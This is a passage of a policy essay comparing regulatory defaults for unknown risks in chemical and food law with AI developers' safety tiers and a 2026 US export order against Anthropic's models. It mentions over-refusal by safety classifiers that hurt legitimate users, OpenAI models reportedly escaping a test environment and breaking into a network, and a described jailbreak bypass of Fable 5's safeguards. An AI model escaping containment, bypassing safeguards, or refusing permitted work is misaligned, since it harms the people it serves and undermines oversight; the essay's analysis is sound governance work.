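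Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't delete their copies. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people who had already downloaded them could keep using and sharing them. A developer can also publish a safer version or change the licence, but neither step forces anybody to give up the old version.

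Recalling a dangerous toaster works partly because its owners don't want a fire, but someone using a model to attack a hospital has no such reason to delete it. The AI Act allows the Commission to require providers to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the weights have been published, such an order can at most reduce new downloads and persuade law-abiding users to stop.

A regulator therefore has to consider later changes in risk before the developer publishes the weights. In the earlier example, the heavy tier was worthwhile above a 0.99% chance of danger. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous now and a further 1% chance of becoming dangerous when better tools appear. If the developer keeps control of the model, the regulator can start with the light tier and change the rating if those tools arrive. If the light tier would allow the developer to publish the weights,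 the regulator should count both possibilities, and the combined 1.5% is high enough to justify the heavy tier.

Publishing a model's weights helps with re-rating in one way, because thousands of outside researchers can test the model and may find a danger its developer missed. Such a discovery can help regulators classify the next model correctly. For the model already in circulation, regulators can mainly try to limit the damage, for example by warning likely targets and getting software companies to fix the flaws it can exploit.

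## What chemicals and food law do when the risk is unknown

Every regulatory system has a default rule for products that nobody has classified yet, even if the law doesn't mention them, because a product is either on sale in the meantime or it isn't. Over several decades, regulators of chemicals and food have tried four such defaults for tens of thousands of substances that had received little thorough testing.

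| Default | Main example | Who must produce the evidence | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed until shown dangerous | US law of 1976, for chemicals already on sale | The regulator | Sales continue |
| Barred until data or approval arrive | The EU's REACH and novel food laws | The company | No sales |
| Allowed under conditions | US orders for new chemicals since 2016 | The company, if the order demands tests | Sales continue within the order's limits |
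| Cautious limit inferred from similar things | The threshold of toxicological concern | Scientists who have tested similar substances | Use is acceptable below the limit |

### Allowed until shown dangerous

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 applied this default to every chemical already on the market. Companies could keep selling each one until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) built a case against it. There were about 62,000 of these chemicals when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. Stephenson (2006) described the results to the US Senate in *Chemical Regulation*, on behalf of GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

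EPA could make companies test a chemical only by issuing a rule. It first had to find that the existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that large-scale production could bring substantial exposure. For a chemical with low production, the agency therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could require tests. Each rule took between two and ten years. By 2006 EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals.

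Even with test results, EPA still had to prove an unreasonable risk to a standard that courts would accept. In thirty years it restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned most uses of asbestos, a well-known cause of cancer. Two years later a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban because EPA had not properly considered less restrictive measures. EPA did not ban the last type of asbestos still being imported until 2024, under an amended law.

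This default also gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals, because they had to report any substantial danger they found. EPA later asked companies to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 chemicals produced in high volumes, and for more than 200 of them, no company came forward.

EPA gave new chemicals a little more attention. A company had to notify the agency 90 days before manufacturing one and hand over any test data it had, but it didn't have to run any tests. EPA's scientists estimated the chemical's toxicity by comparing it with similar molecules. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency dropped about 80% of these chemicals from review without a formal finding on their risk, and companies could then sell them.

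The 1976 default made some sense, because most of the 62,000 chemicals probably do little harm in the amounts people encounter, and no agency could feasibly have halted production until it had reviewed them all. The approach works best for harms that appear quickly and have an obvious cause, such as a cleaning product that burns the skin. It works less well for asbestos cancers, which usually appear decades after people breathe the dust, when many more people have already breathed it.

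### Barred until data or approval arrive

The EU shifted the burden of proof to companies with REACH's rule of "no data, no market". Before selling a substance, a company has to register it with the test data required for the quantity it makes or imports. In 2009 the GAO contrasted this with American law, which didn't require companies to test new chemicals and made it slow for the EPA to obtain data.

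Registration is less demanding than the slogan suggests. The European Chemicals Agency checks that the file is complete, normally within three weeks, and the company can then start selling. Agency staff examine only some files in depth, usually later. A registered substance therefore has a complete file but may not be safe. Companies could also keep selling most existing chemicals while they gathered the data, in some cases until 2018.

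In January 2020 the EU restricted bisphenol A in till receipts because it could harm the unborn children of pregnant cashiers. Many paper makers switched to a close relative, bisphenol S, which companies had already registered. In 2023 the EU listed bisphenol S as a substance of very high concern because it too can damage reproduction and disrupt hormones.

EU food law goes further and requires approval for novel foods, which are foods that people in the EU didn't eat to a significant degree before 15 May 1997. The company has to submit safety studies, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives an opinion, and the Commission and member states then decide. The product stays off the market while safety questions remain unanswered. In 2022 EFSA suspended its work on cannabidiol, a cannabis extract, because the data on its effects on the liver, the nervous system and hormones had too many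 gaps. A traditional food from outside the EU can take a shorter route if people elsewhere have eaten it safely for at least 25 years, so a record of safe use can replace some of the studies.

This protection delays products and raises costs for companies and their customers. A full study of reproduction in rats can cost several hundred thousand euros, which a large manufacturer can spread over thousands of tonnes but a small one can't. Flavourings also need approval. The company Givaudan applied for approval of a cooling ingredient for chewing gum in October 2021, and EFSA published its favourable opinion, *Flavouring group evaluation 419 (FGE.419)* (Younes, Aquilina and colleagues, 2024), in May 2024. The company took more than six months of that time to answer EFSA's questions. In the United States, an expert panel run by the flavouring industry had judged the same ingredient safe under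 the self-declaration system for food ingredients.

### Allowed under conditions while evidence is short

Congress changed the American default for new chemicals in 2016. EPA must now reach a finding on every notice, in principle within 90 days. A company can proceed without restrictions only if the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. If the information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation, EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical's manufacture or use. The company may start production while it develops the missing information, but only within the terms of the order.

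Suppose a company wants to make a new solvent and nobody has studied its effects on the lungs. EPA might let production start if the company uses sealed equipment, gives workers respirators and completes an inhalation study before output passes a set cap. The company can earn money while it gathers evidence. It also has a reason to finish the study, since a good result could persuade EPA to relax the restrictions.

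EPA's figures from June 2016 to April 2025 show how it used these powers.

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Barred, at least until the company ran tests | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

The 1% probably understates how many chemicals the system kept out, because a company that expects a strict order can withdraw its notice. Under the old law, EPA counted 2,082 notices that companies had withdrawn "in face of action", more than the 1,729 orders it issued.

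However, a federal court cancelled nine of the 23 bans in March 2024. The nine applied to Inhance, a company that treats plastic containers with fluorine. The process creates PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals, some of which can cause cancer. Inhance had used it for about forty years, and the court ruled that EPA could not treat it as a new use. The agency would have to use its procedure for existing chemicals, which puts more of the burden on EPA. The outcome therefore depended more on how long Inhance had used the process than on how dangerous the chemicals were.

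The default also varied with the officials applying it. EPA allowed 16% of completed notices without restrictions in the 2018 fiscal year, 66% in 2019 and 14% in 2023. In 2019 EPA cleared some chemicals for the uses that companies intended and relied on a separate rule requiring anyone planning a different use to notify it first. The campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (2020) argued that the law required an order whenever a reasonably foreseeable use might be risky or the information was insufficient. The mix of chemicals may explain part of the change, but a swing that large suggests that EPA's reading of the law mattered a great deal.

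An order protects people only from the dangers it covers. In 2009 EPA used the old law's version of these orders to let DuPont make GenX, a PFAS meant to replace one that builds up in human blood. DuPont had to capture 99% of what the process released. In 2017 residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in their drinking water. Much of it came from another process at the same plant, which made GenX as a by-product and which the order didn't cover. In 2021 EPA set a lower safe daily dose for GenX than it was then using for the older chemical, though it has since cut the older chemical's figure much further.

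Case-by-case orders take a lot of work. The 2016 reform required EPA to make about five times as many findings. The agency met the 90-day review deadline less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, counted 446 new chemicals under review in 2026, of which 409 had passed 90 days and 307 had waited at least a year. GAO also found delays for chemicals already on sale. EPA finished the first step on time for the first ten it examined under the new law but missed all but one of the later deadlines.

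Neither side is satisfied with TSCA, the US chemicals law. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two campaign groups sued in August 2026 over EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors. The same month, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (SEJ, 2026).

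### A limit inferred from similar substances

Food scientists often find traces of a chemical that nobody has tested. They can't order years of animal studies for every trace, so they use the threshold of toxicological concern, a daily intake below which harm is unlikely for almost any chemical of the same general type. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) sets out the version that EFSA uses. Most chemicals fall into one of three "Cramer classes", based mainly on their structure. The thresholds are in micrograms (µg), or millionths of a gram.

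| Type of chemical | Daily limit per kg of body weight | Daily limit for a 60 kg adult |
|---|---|---|
| Class I: simple structures that the body breaks down efficiently, such as common carbohydrates | 30 µg | 1,800 µg |
| Class II: less innocuous structures, but without features that suggest toxicity | 9 µg | 540 µg |
| Class III: structures that give no strong reason to presume safety | 1.5 µg | 90 µg |
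| Organophosphates and carbamates, which include many insecticides | 0.3 µg | 18 µg |
| Chemicals that might damage DNA or cause cancer | 0.0025 µg | 0.15 µg |

The limits for the three classes come from 613 chemicals that scientists had already tested on animals. For each chemical, researchers took the most cautious estimate of the dose that did no harm. They then found the dose that was harmless for 95% of the chemicals in each class, which for Class III was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. They divided this by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people, which gives the limit of 1.5 µg. About one chemical in 20 has a harmless dose below the one found for its class, so its safety margin is smaller than 100.

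Givaudan's chewing-gum flavouring shows how the method works. The flavouring showed no sign of damaging DNA in tests on bacteria and human cells, so the lowest limit didn't apply. Its structure put it in Class III, which has a limit of 90 µg a day. To estimate intake, the company had ten people chew the gum, and after half an hour it still held about 87% of the flavouring. EFSA's experts assumed that people swallow 20%, which comes to 45 µg a day for an adult and 28 µg for a three-year-old. Both figures are below the limit, so under EFSA's procedure for flavourings the company needed no further safety data.

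The child's result depends on the unit, however. The experts compared total daily amounts. A 15 kg child would take in 1.9 µg per kilogram of body weight, above the Class III limit of 1.5 µg per kilogram in More and colleagues' version of the method.

Givaudan had also run a 90-day study in rats, so the method's result can be checked. Female rats that ate the flavouring developed heavier thyroid glands, which the experts treated as harmful. They cautiously estimated that the effect begins at a dose of 0.71 milligrams per kilogram a day. That is 887 times an adult's estimated intake and 374 times a child's, so Younes and colleagues concluded that the flavouring was safe at the proposed level. The threshold method would have led to the same conclusion even if nobody had known about the thyroid effect.

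Exceeding the limit means that the regulator needs evidence about the substance itself, not that the substance is dangerous. *Flavouring group evaluation 418 (FGE. 418)* (Castle, Andreassen and colleagues, 2025) assessed a savoury flavouring that adults would consume at an estimated 860 µg a day. This is nearly ten times the Class III limit, so the assessment had to rely on animal studies. Rats showed no harmful effects at about 55,000 times the adult intake, a much larger margin than for the chewing-gum ingredient.

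In *Threshold of Toxicological Concern*, Batke and colleagues checked the limits against other data, on 137 chemicals that cause cancer without damaging DNA. The data supported a Class III limit of 2 µg per kilogram, slightly more lenient than the existing 1.5 µg, but only after they left out 25 chemicals likely to build up in the body. The method therefore depends on scientists knowing which substances to exclude. EFSA's exclusions include metals, steroids, proteins, nanomaterials and chemicals that accumulate. EFSA also excludes silicon-based organic compounds because the 613 chemicals didn't include any. *Development of a New Threshold of Toxicological Concern Database* notes that some researchers doubt the 613 represent chemicals outside food well enough.

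### Precaution in EU law

The EU's stricter defaults draw on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious danger before scientists have proved it. In February 2000, the European Commission published a communication explaining how it would apply the principle. Officials should begin with the fullest scientific evaluation they can get and identify what remains uncertain. They may then decide not to act. If they do act, the measure must be proportionate to the level of protection they want, consistent with measures in similar cases, and free of discrimination. They must examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, review the measure as new evidence arrives, and be able to say who should produce that evidence.

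A court applied similar conditions in the Pfizer judgment of September 2002. Farmers had long fed animals small amounts of virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, which could make a related human medicine ineffective. The EU's scientific committee thought the evidence too weak to show an immediate risk. The Council of the EU banned the additive anyway in 1998, and Pfizer, the only company that produced it, sued.

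The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It ruled that authorities don't have to wait for full proof of a danger, but can't act on a purely hypothetical one. Their decision must have adequate support in the scientific data available at the time. They also can't insist on zero risk, because no company can prove that a product will never do harm. If they reject their advisers' opinion, they must give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court also found the ban proportionate. The ban was provisional, and the EU had to re-examine it by the end of 2000.

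The judgment is most useful for uncertainty in Stirling's sense. It helps little with ignorance, because officials can't cite data about a danger nobody has thought of. The choice of default therefore matters most under deep ignorance, which a law such as the novel food regulation can cover because it makes the company produce evidence before anybody suspects a specific harm.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

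In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation. Delaying a drug can leave patients untreated, and closing a nuclear plant can mean burning more coal. If authorities must prevent anything that might cause serious harm, they can neither allow the drug or the plant nor stop them. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

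Delaying a new chemical can also cause harm if it would replace a more dangerous one. Suppose an existing solvent makes ten workers ill each year. A possible replacement has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of making 40 workers ill each year, or four on average. Delaying the replacement by two years would then cause 12 more illnesses on average than approving it immediately. In GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed*, six of the 19 manufacturers interviewed said that EPA's delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones, which the report adds might be safer. The manufacturers have an interest in criticizing delays, but the effect they describe is plausible.

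One reply is that few authorities apply the version Sunstein attacks. Regulatory Frontlines' *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(4)* distinguishes a strong version, in which people proposing an activity must show that it does no significant harm, from a weak one, in which people proposing precautions carry the burden of proof. It also describes precaution in Europe as a temporary measure while scientists gather more information. The Commission's version requires officials to consider the harm done by precautions, so they can't ignore the untreated patients.

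The philosopher Daniel Steel's more general answer is that anyone who applies the precautionary principle should first state how serious a harm must be, and how much evidence of it is needed, to justify a precaution. They should then apply the same standard to harms the precaution itself might cause. If there is good evidence that a chemical causes cancer and only a vague worry that its replacement is worse, the principle supports a ban. If both dangers meet the standard, officials have to find a different measure, such as allowing the chemical under certain conditions.

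Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, would restrict the principle to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is both realistic and unacceptable, and people give up little that they care about by avoiding it. Sunstein accepts a similar rule for catastrophes. These limits keep the principle from contradicting itself, but they make it depend on how much people lose by taking the precaution. Waiting two and a half years for a chewing-gum flavouring harms almost nobody, but many people could die during the same wait for a life-saving drug.

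### What these defaults need and AI models lack

Each default depends on its own conditions, and general-purpose AI models don't meet several of them. The threshold of toxicological concern needs a reference class, a large group of similar things whose dangers people have already measured. AI regulators have only a few dozen models near the EU's compute threshold, and no agreed way to predict a dangerous ability from a model's design. More and colleagues exclude from the threshold approach any substance whose structure falls outside the range of their database. A regulator following that rule would have to exclude every model more capable than its predecessors. A small model well behind the frontier is a better candidate for the approach, because people have used many like it.

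The method also relies on dose. Regulators can make most chemicals safe by keeping the amount small, and they can estimate how much people will swallow. Dividing by 100 has no obvious equivalent for an AI model. Limiting the number of users reduces some of the harm, but one user may be enough for a serious cyberattack.

A default that bars a product until tests are complete also assumes that the results will last. They do for chemicals, whose properties are stable. A molecule of the chewing-gum flavouring will be the same in ten years, so the rat study will still apply. But a model's abilities can grow while its weights stay the same.

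A "no data, no market" rule also needs tests that are affordable and informative. Laboratories in different countries follow the same international protocols for the bacterial and cell tests that the flavouring passed. AI testers have few settled protocols, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Under such a rule, an AI regulator would therefore receive complete files but might still not know which models were safe, much as happened with bisphenol S.

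Allowing AI models until somebody shows they are dangerous would make early tests unnecessary, but it works only if people can detect and stop harm in time. That is realistic for bad advice from a chatbot but not for published weights. Allowing a model under conditions requires less knowledge than the other defaults, because limits on access can reduce several kinds of harm at once, including some nobody has identified. But the developer has to keep control of the model, and the conditions have to cover the way the harm occurs, which the order for GenX didn't.

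## What AI developers and governments do when they cannot rule out danger

Several leading AI developers chose a default for models of unknown risk before any law required one. In their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks, they describe dangerous capabilities in advance, along with the safeguards that a model with each capability would need. They then test each new model. A company can release a model with ordinary safeguards only if it can show that the model lacks the capability. Otherwise, it has to apply the stricter safeguards, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

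Like EU novel food law, this procedure makes the company produce the evidence. But a model that fails can still go on sale under conditions, as a new chemical can under an EPA order. The company also writes the rule, runs the tests and judges the results, and weak tests make it easier to rule out danger. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its public log of changes to its framework (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It considered the resulting risk minimal.

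### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 safeguards instead of the ordinary ASL-2 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

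Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company first applied ASL-3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to keep ASL-2 safeguards, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary and expected to improve them through use.

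That model was Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. It clearly outperformed 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. In one trial, volunteers drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus about 13 points. Producing a weapon takes much more than a written plan, so this didn't establish that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out.

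Anthropic released the model while still evaluating it, and said that it might lower the model to ASL-2 if the tests turned out well. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day in May 2025, had improved less and stayed under ASL-2, so the procedure could still distinguish between new models at that point.

Anthropic designed most of the new safeguards on use to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get round a model's restrictions. Making a weapon takes many steps over a long period, so Anthropic reasoned that an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly. It trained separate language models, called classifiers, to read requests and answers in real time and block the harmful ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, searched past conversations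 for jailbreaks the classifiers had missed, and offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. To protect the weights from theft, it limited how much data could leave its network and began requiring two people to authorise access.

The main burden on users was that the safeguards refused some harmless requests. In January 2025 Anthropic's researchers had reported that a research version of the classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. Anthropic expected the version for Opus 4 to block fewer legitimate requests and to add only moderate computing costs. This means C_over was small, so even a low probability of danger would justify the stricter safeguards.

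Anthropic also controlled what ASL-3 required. Eight days before it released Opus 4, it narrowed the range of insider threats that the security standard covered. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, and the amended version excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. If companies can edit their own tiers, an outside reviewer has to check whether the safeguards have changed as well as whether the model is in the right tier.

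### Later precautionary decisions

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this. As a precaution, it still treated the model as High and applied that tier's safeguards, including monitors that checked conversations about biology. In August it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

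By 2026 developers were making similar decisions about hacking. In April Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to a small number of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later it released a Mythos-class model to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The public version, Fable 5, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners. The two differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 because it believed it could keep ordinary users from reaching the dangerous capability, which it had not ruled out.

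This belief depended on classifiers that deliberately blocked many probably harmless requests. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained. Refusals can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network. The victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

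OpenAI remained cautious about GPT-5.6 Sol even after ruling out the highest level of hacking risk under the conditions it tested. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below "Critical", the top tier for hacking in its framework. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) nevertheless cites uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools as one reason for stronger safeguards and a gradual release.

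### When nearly every new model fails the rule-out

A precautionary default distinguishes between models only while some of them can still be shown to be low-risk. When Anthropic (2026) published version 3 of its policy in February, it wrote that its models now passed most of the quick and easy biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low. The tests were also not enough to show that the risk was high, a situation Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

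This was tolerable for ASL-3 because Anthropic found it could apply those safeguards at a reasonable cost. If every capable new model gets the same classifiers, the tier no longer distinguishes between models, but the public is protected and users of harmless models lose little.

"We can't rule it out" may not be a good enough reason to adopt the safeguards of the tier above ASL-3. In the earlier example, unneeded safeguards cost 2 and the heavy tier was worthwhile above a 0.99% chance of danger. Suppose the next tier's safeguards cost 100. If the harm they prevent is still 200, the threshold rises to 33%. If that harm is ten times larger, the threshold is 4.8%. In either case, a 2% chance of danger would justify ASL-3 but not the tier above it.

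A developer in this position also has a reason to interpret ambiguous results as ruling out the danger. Anthropic came close to this problem in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic admitted in its change log that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, although its policy did not yet require one. This was sensible because it made less depend on a doubtful classification. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed the threshold.

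### What replaced the fixed tiers

Anthropic has revised version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times. Version 3.4 (2026), effective from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards if Anthropic couldn't rule the capability out | Anthropic keeps safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
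| Automated AI research | A written case for safety once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with a strong argument for safety as a recommendation to the industry |
| Protecting weights from attackers backed by states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the industry |
| Safeguards that aren't ready in time | An implied promise to pause | A promise to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors |
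| Public reporting | System cards about new models | System cards, and a Risk Report every three to six months |

Under the recommendations, developers should now make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely once safeguards are in place, rather than prove that a model lacks a capability. This standard is better when capability tests are inconclusive, since good safeguards can make an unknown capability less important. But it is harder to meet in a way that outsiders can check. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and would like third parties to judge the arguments.

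Anthropic defends the change mainly as a response to competition. It argues that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one company pauses and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It adds that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach, and cites as an example a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable states from stealing weights was "currently not possible". That finding concerns level 5 on RAND's security scale. But the commitment that moved into the industry recommendations was level 4, so the quotation doesn't show that Anthropic couldn't have met it.

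Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* another of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Banks near a capital threshold have a similar incentive, but Anthropic is unusual in admitting to it.

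Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version. They worried mainly that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable signal that the danger was serious, whereas a report admitting high risk would attract much less attention. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs.

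Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's new policy after studying it. The old policy's promise to pause was never unconditional, because a clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without them. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and its Risk Reports cover some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund would rather have an honest account of the limits than a promise the company won't keep. They report that other critics have lost trust in Anthropic because it let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

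The critics' most important remaining objection is that Anthropic still assesses the risk of its own models. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and omits information needed to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review. But if Anthropic finds that a model is below the threshold, that finding does not automatically receive outside review.

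Version 3 therefore supports the view that ruling out danger becomes harder as models improve, at least in biology and AI research. The evidence that the next tier was too expensive is weaker, because it comes from the company that would have had to pay. Either way, Anthropic could change the tier when it became difficult to meet because the framework was voluntary, which a legal duty would not have allowed.

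### The Commerce Department's order

In June 2026 the US government applied a much harsher precaution to Anthropic's newest models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
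| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign person's access to either model, and Anthropic disables both for everybody |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5; OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and Anthropic restores access the next day |
| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

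The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the order led to a worldwide shutdown within hours.

Commerce sent the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching foreign military intelligence.

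Both legal grounds for the order were a stretch. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The military-intelligence rule names specific countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered all foreigners. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He thinks a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point Anthropic and the government disputed.

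### The evidence behind the order

The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time, so its case has to be inferred from what officials and their allies said. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. He called the result a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding.

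Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the day of the order, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The report behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Anthropic said that several weaker models found the same flaws when it tested the report's findings on them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

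If those tests are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but it named the models, so the government could have repeated the comparison and published a different result. Anthropic also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards from before and after the order and thought both were extraordinarily strong.

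Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". No other departments had reviewed it, and Kessler said none had to (S&P Global, 2026). He did not publish the evaluation.

### Whether the order was proportionate

The three questions in the EU's proportionality test are a useful way to judge the order, although American courts don't apply that test to export controls. The order was suitable in the narrow sense that foreign intelligence services couldn't misuse the model once nobody had access to it. It is much less clear how much risk the order removed, since those services could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable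 hacking abilities.

The order is weakest on necessity, because several lighter measures were available. Anthropic eventually trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government could have demanded this while leaving Fable 5 online. If Anthropic had refused to make a fix, as Sacks claims, the government would have a better case for the heavier measure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to respond before acting.

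Even if Anthropic did refuse, that wouldn't explain why the order included Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic relied on giving it only to trusted partners, so the researchers' report revealed little about whether that arrangement was safe. Commerce accepted this two weeks later when it exempted trusted partners, including American organisations that defend critical infrastructure. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce could have included both exemptions in the original order.

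The Commerce Department might reply that export law gave it no way to order a better classifier. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, the department may have had no option except private orders to individual companies. If so, a licence requirement was the lightest tool it had, although it could still have written a narrower one. Such a lack of options is also a good argument for a law with milder powers, which the senators and Anthropic have both asked for.

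As for balance, the shutdown cut off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, including people who used it to defend computer systems. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, which counts in the government's favour, but users couldn't have known that in advance. The order of 12 June would fail the test on the public evidence, which shows only a small gain in safety compared with this loss. Secret evidence could change that conclusion, and there are good reasons not to publish instructions for a jailbreak. But an authority that asks for a precaution has to give reasons that somebody can examine, and the government could have shown such evidence to a court or the company in private.

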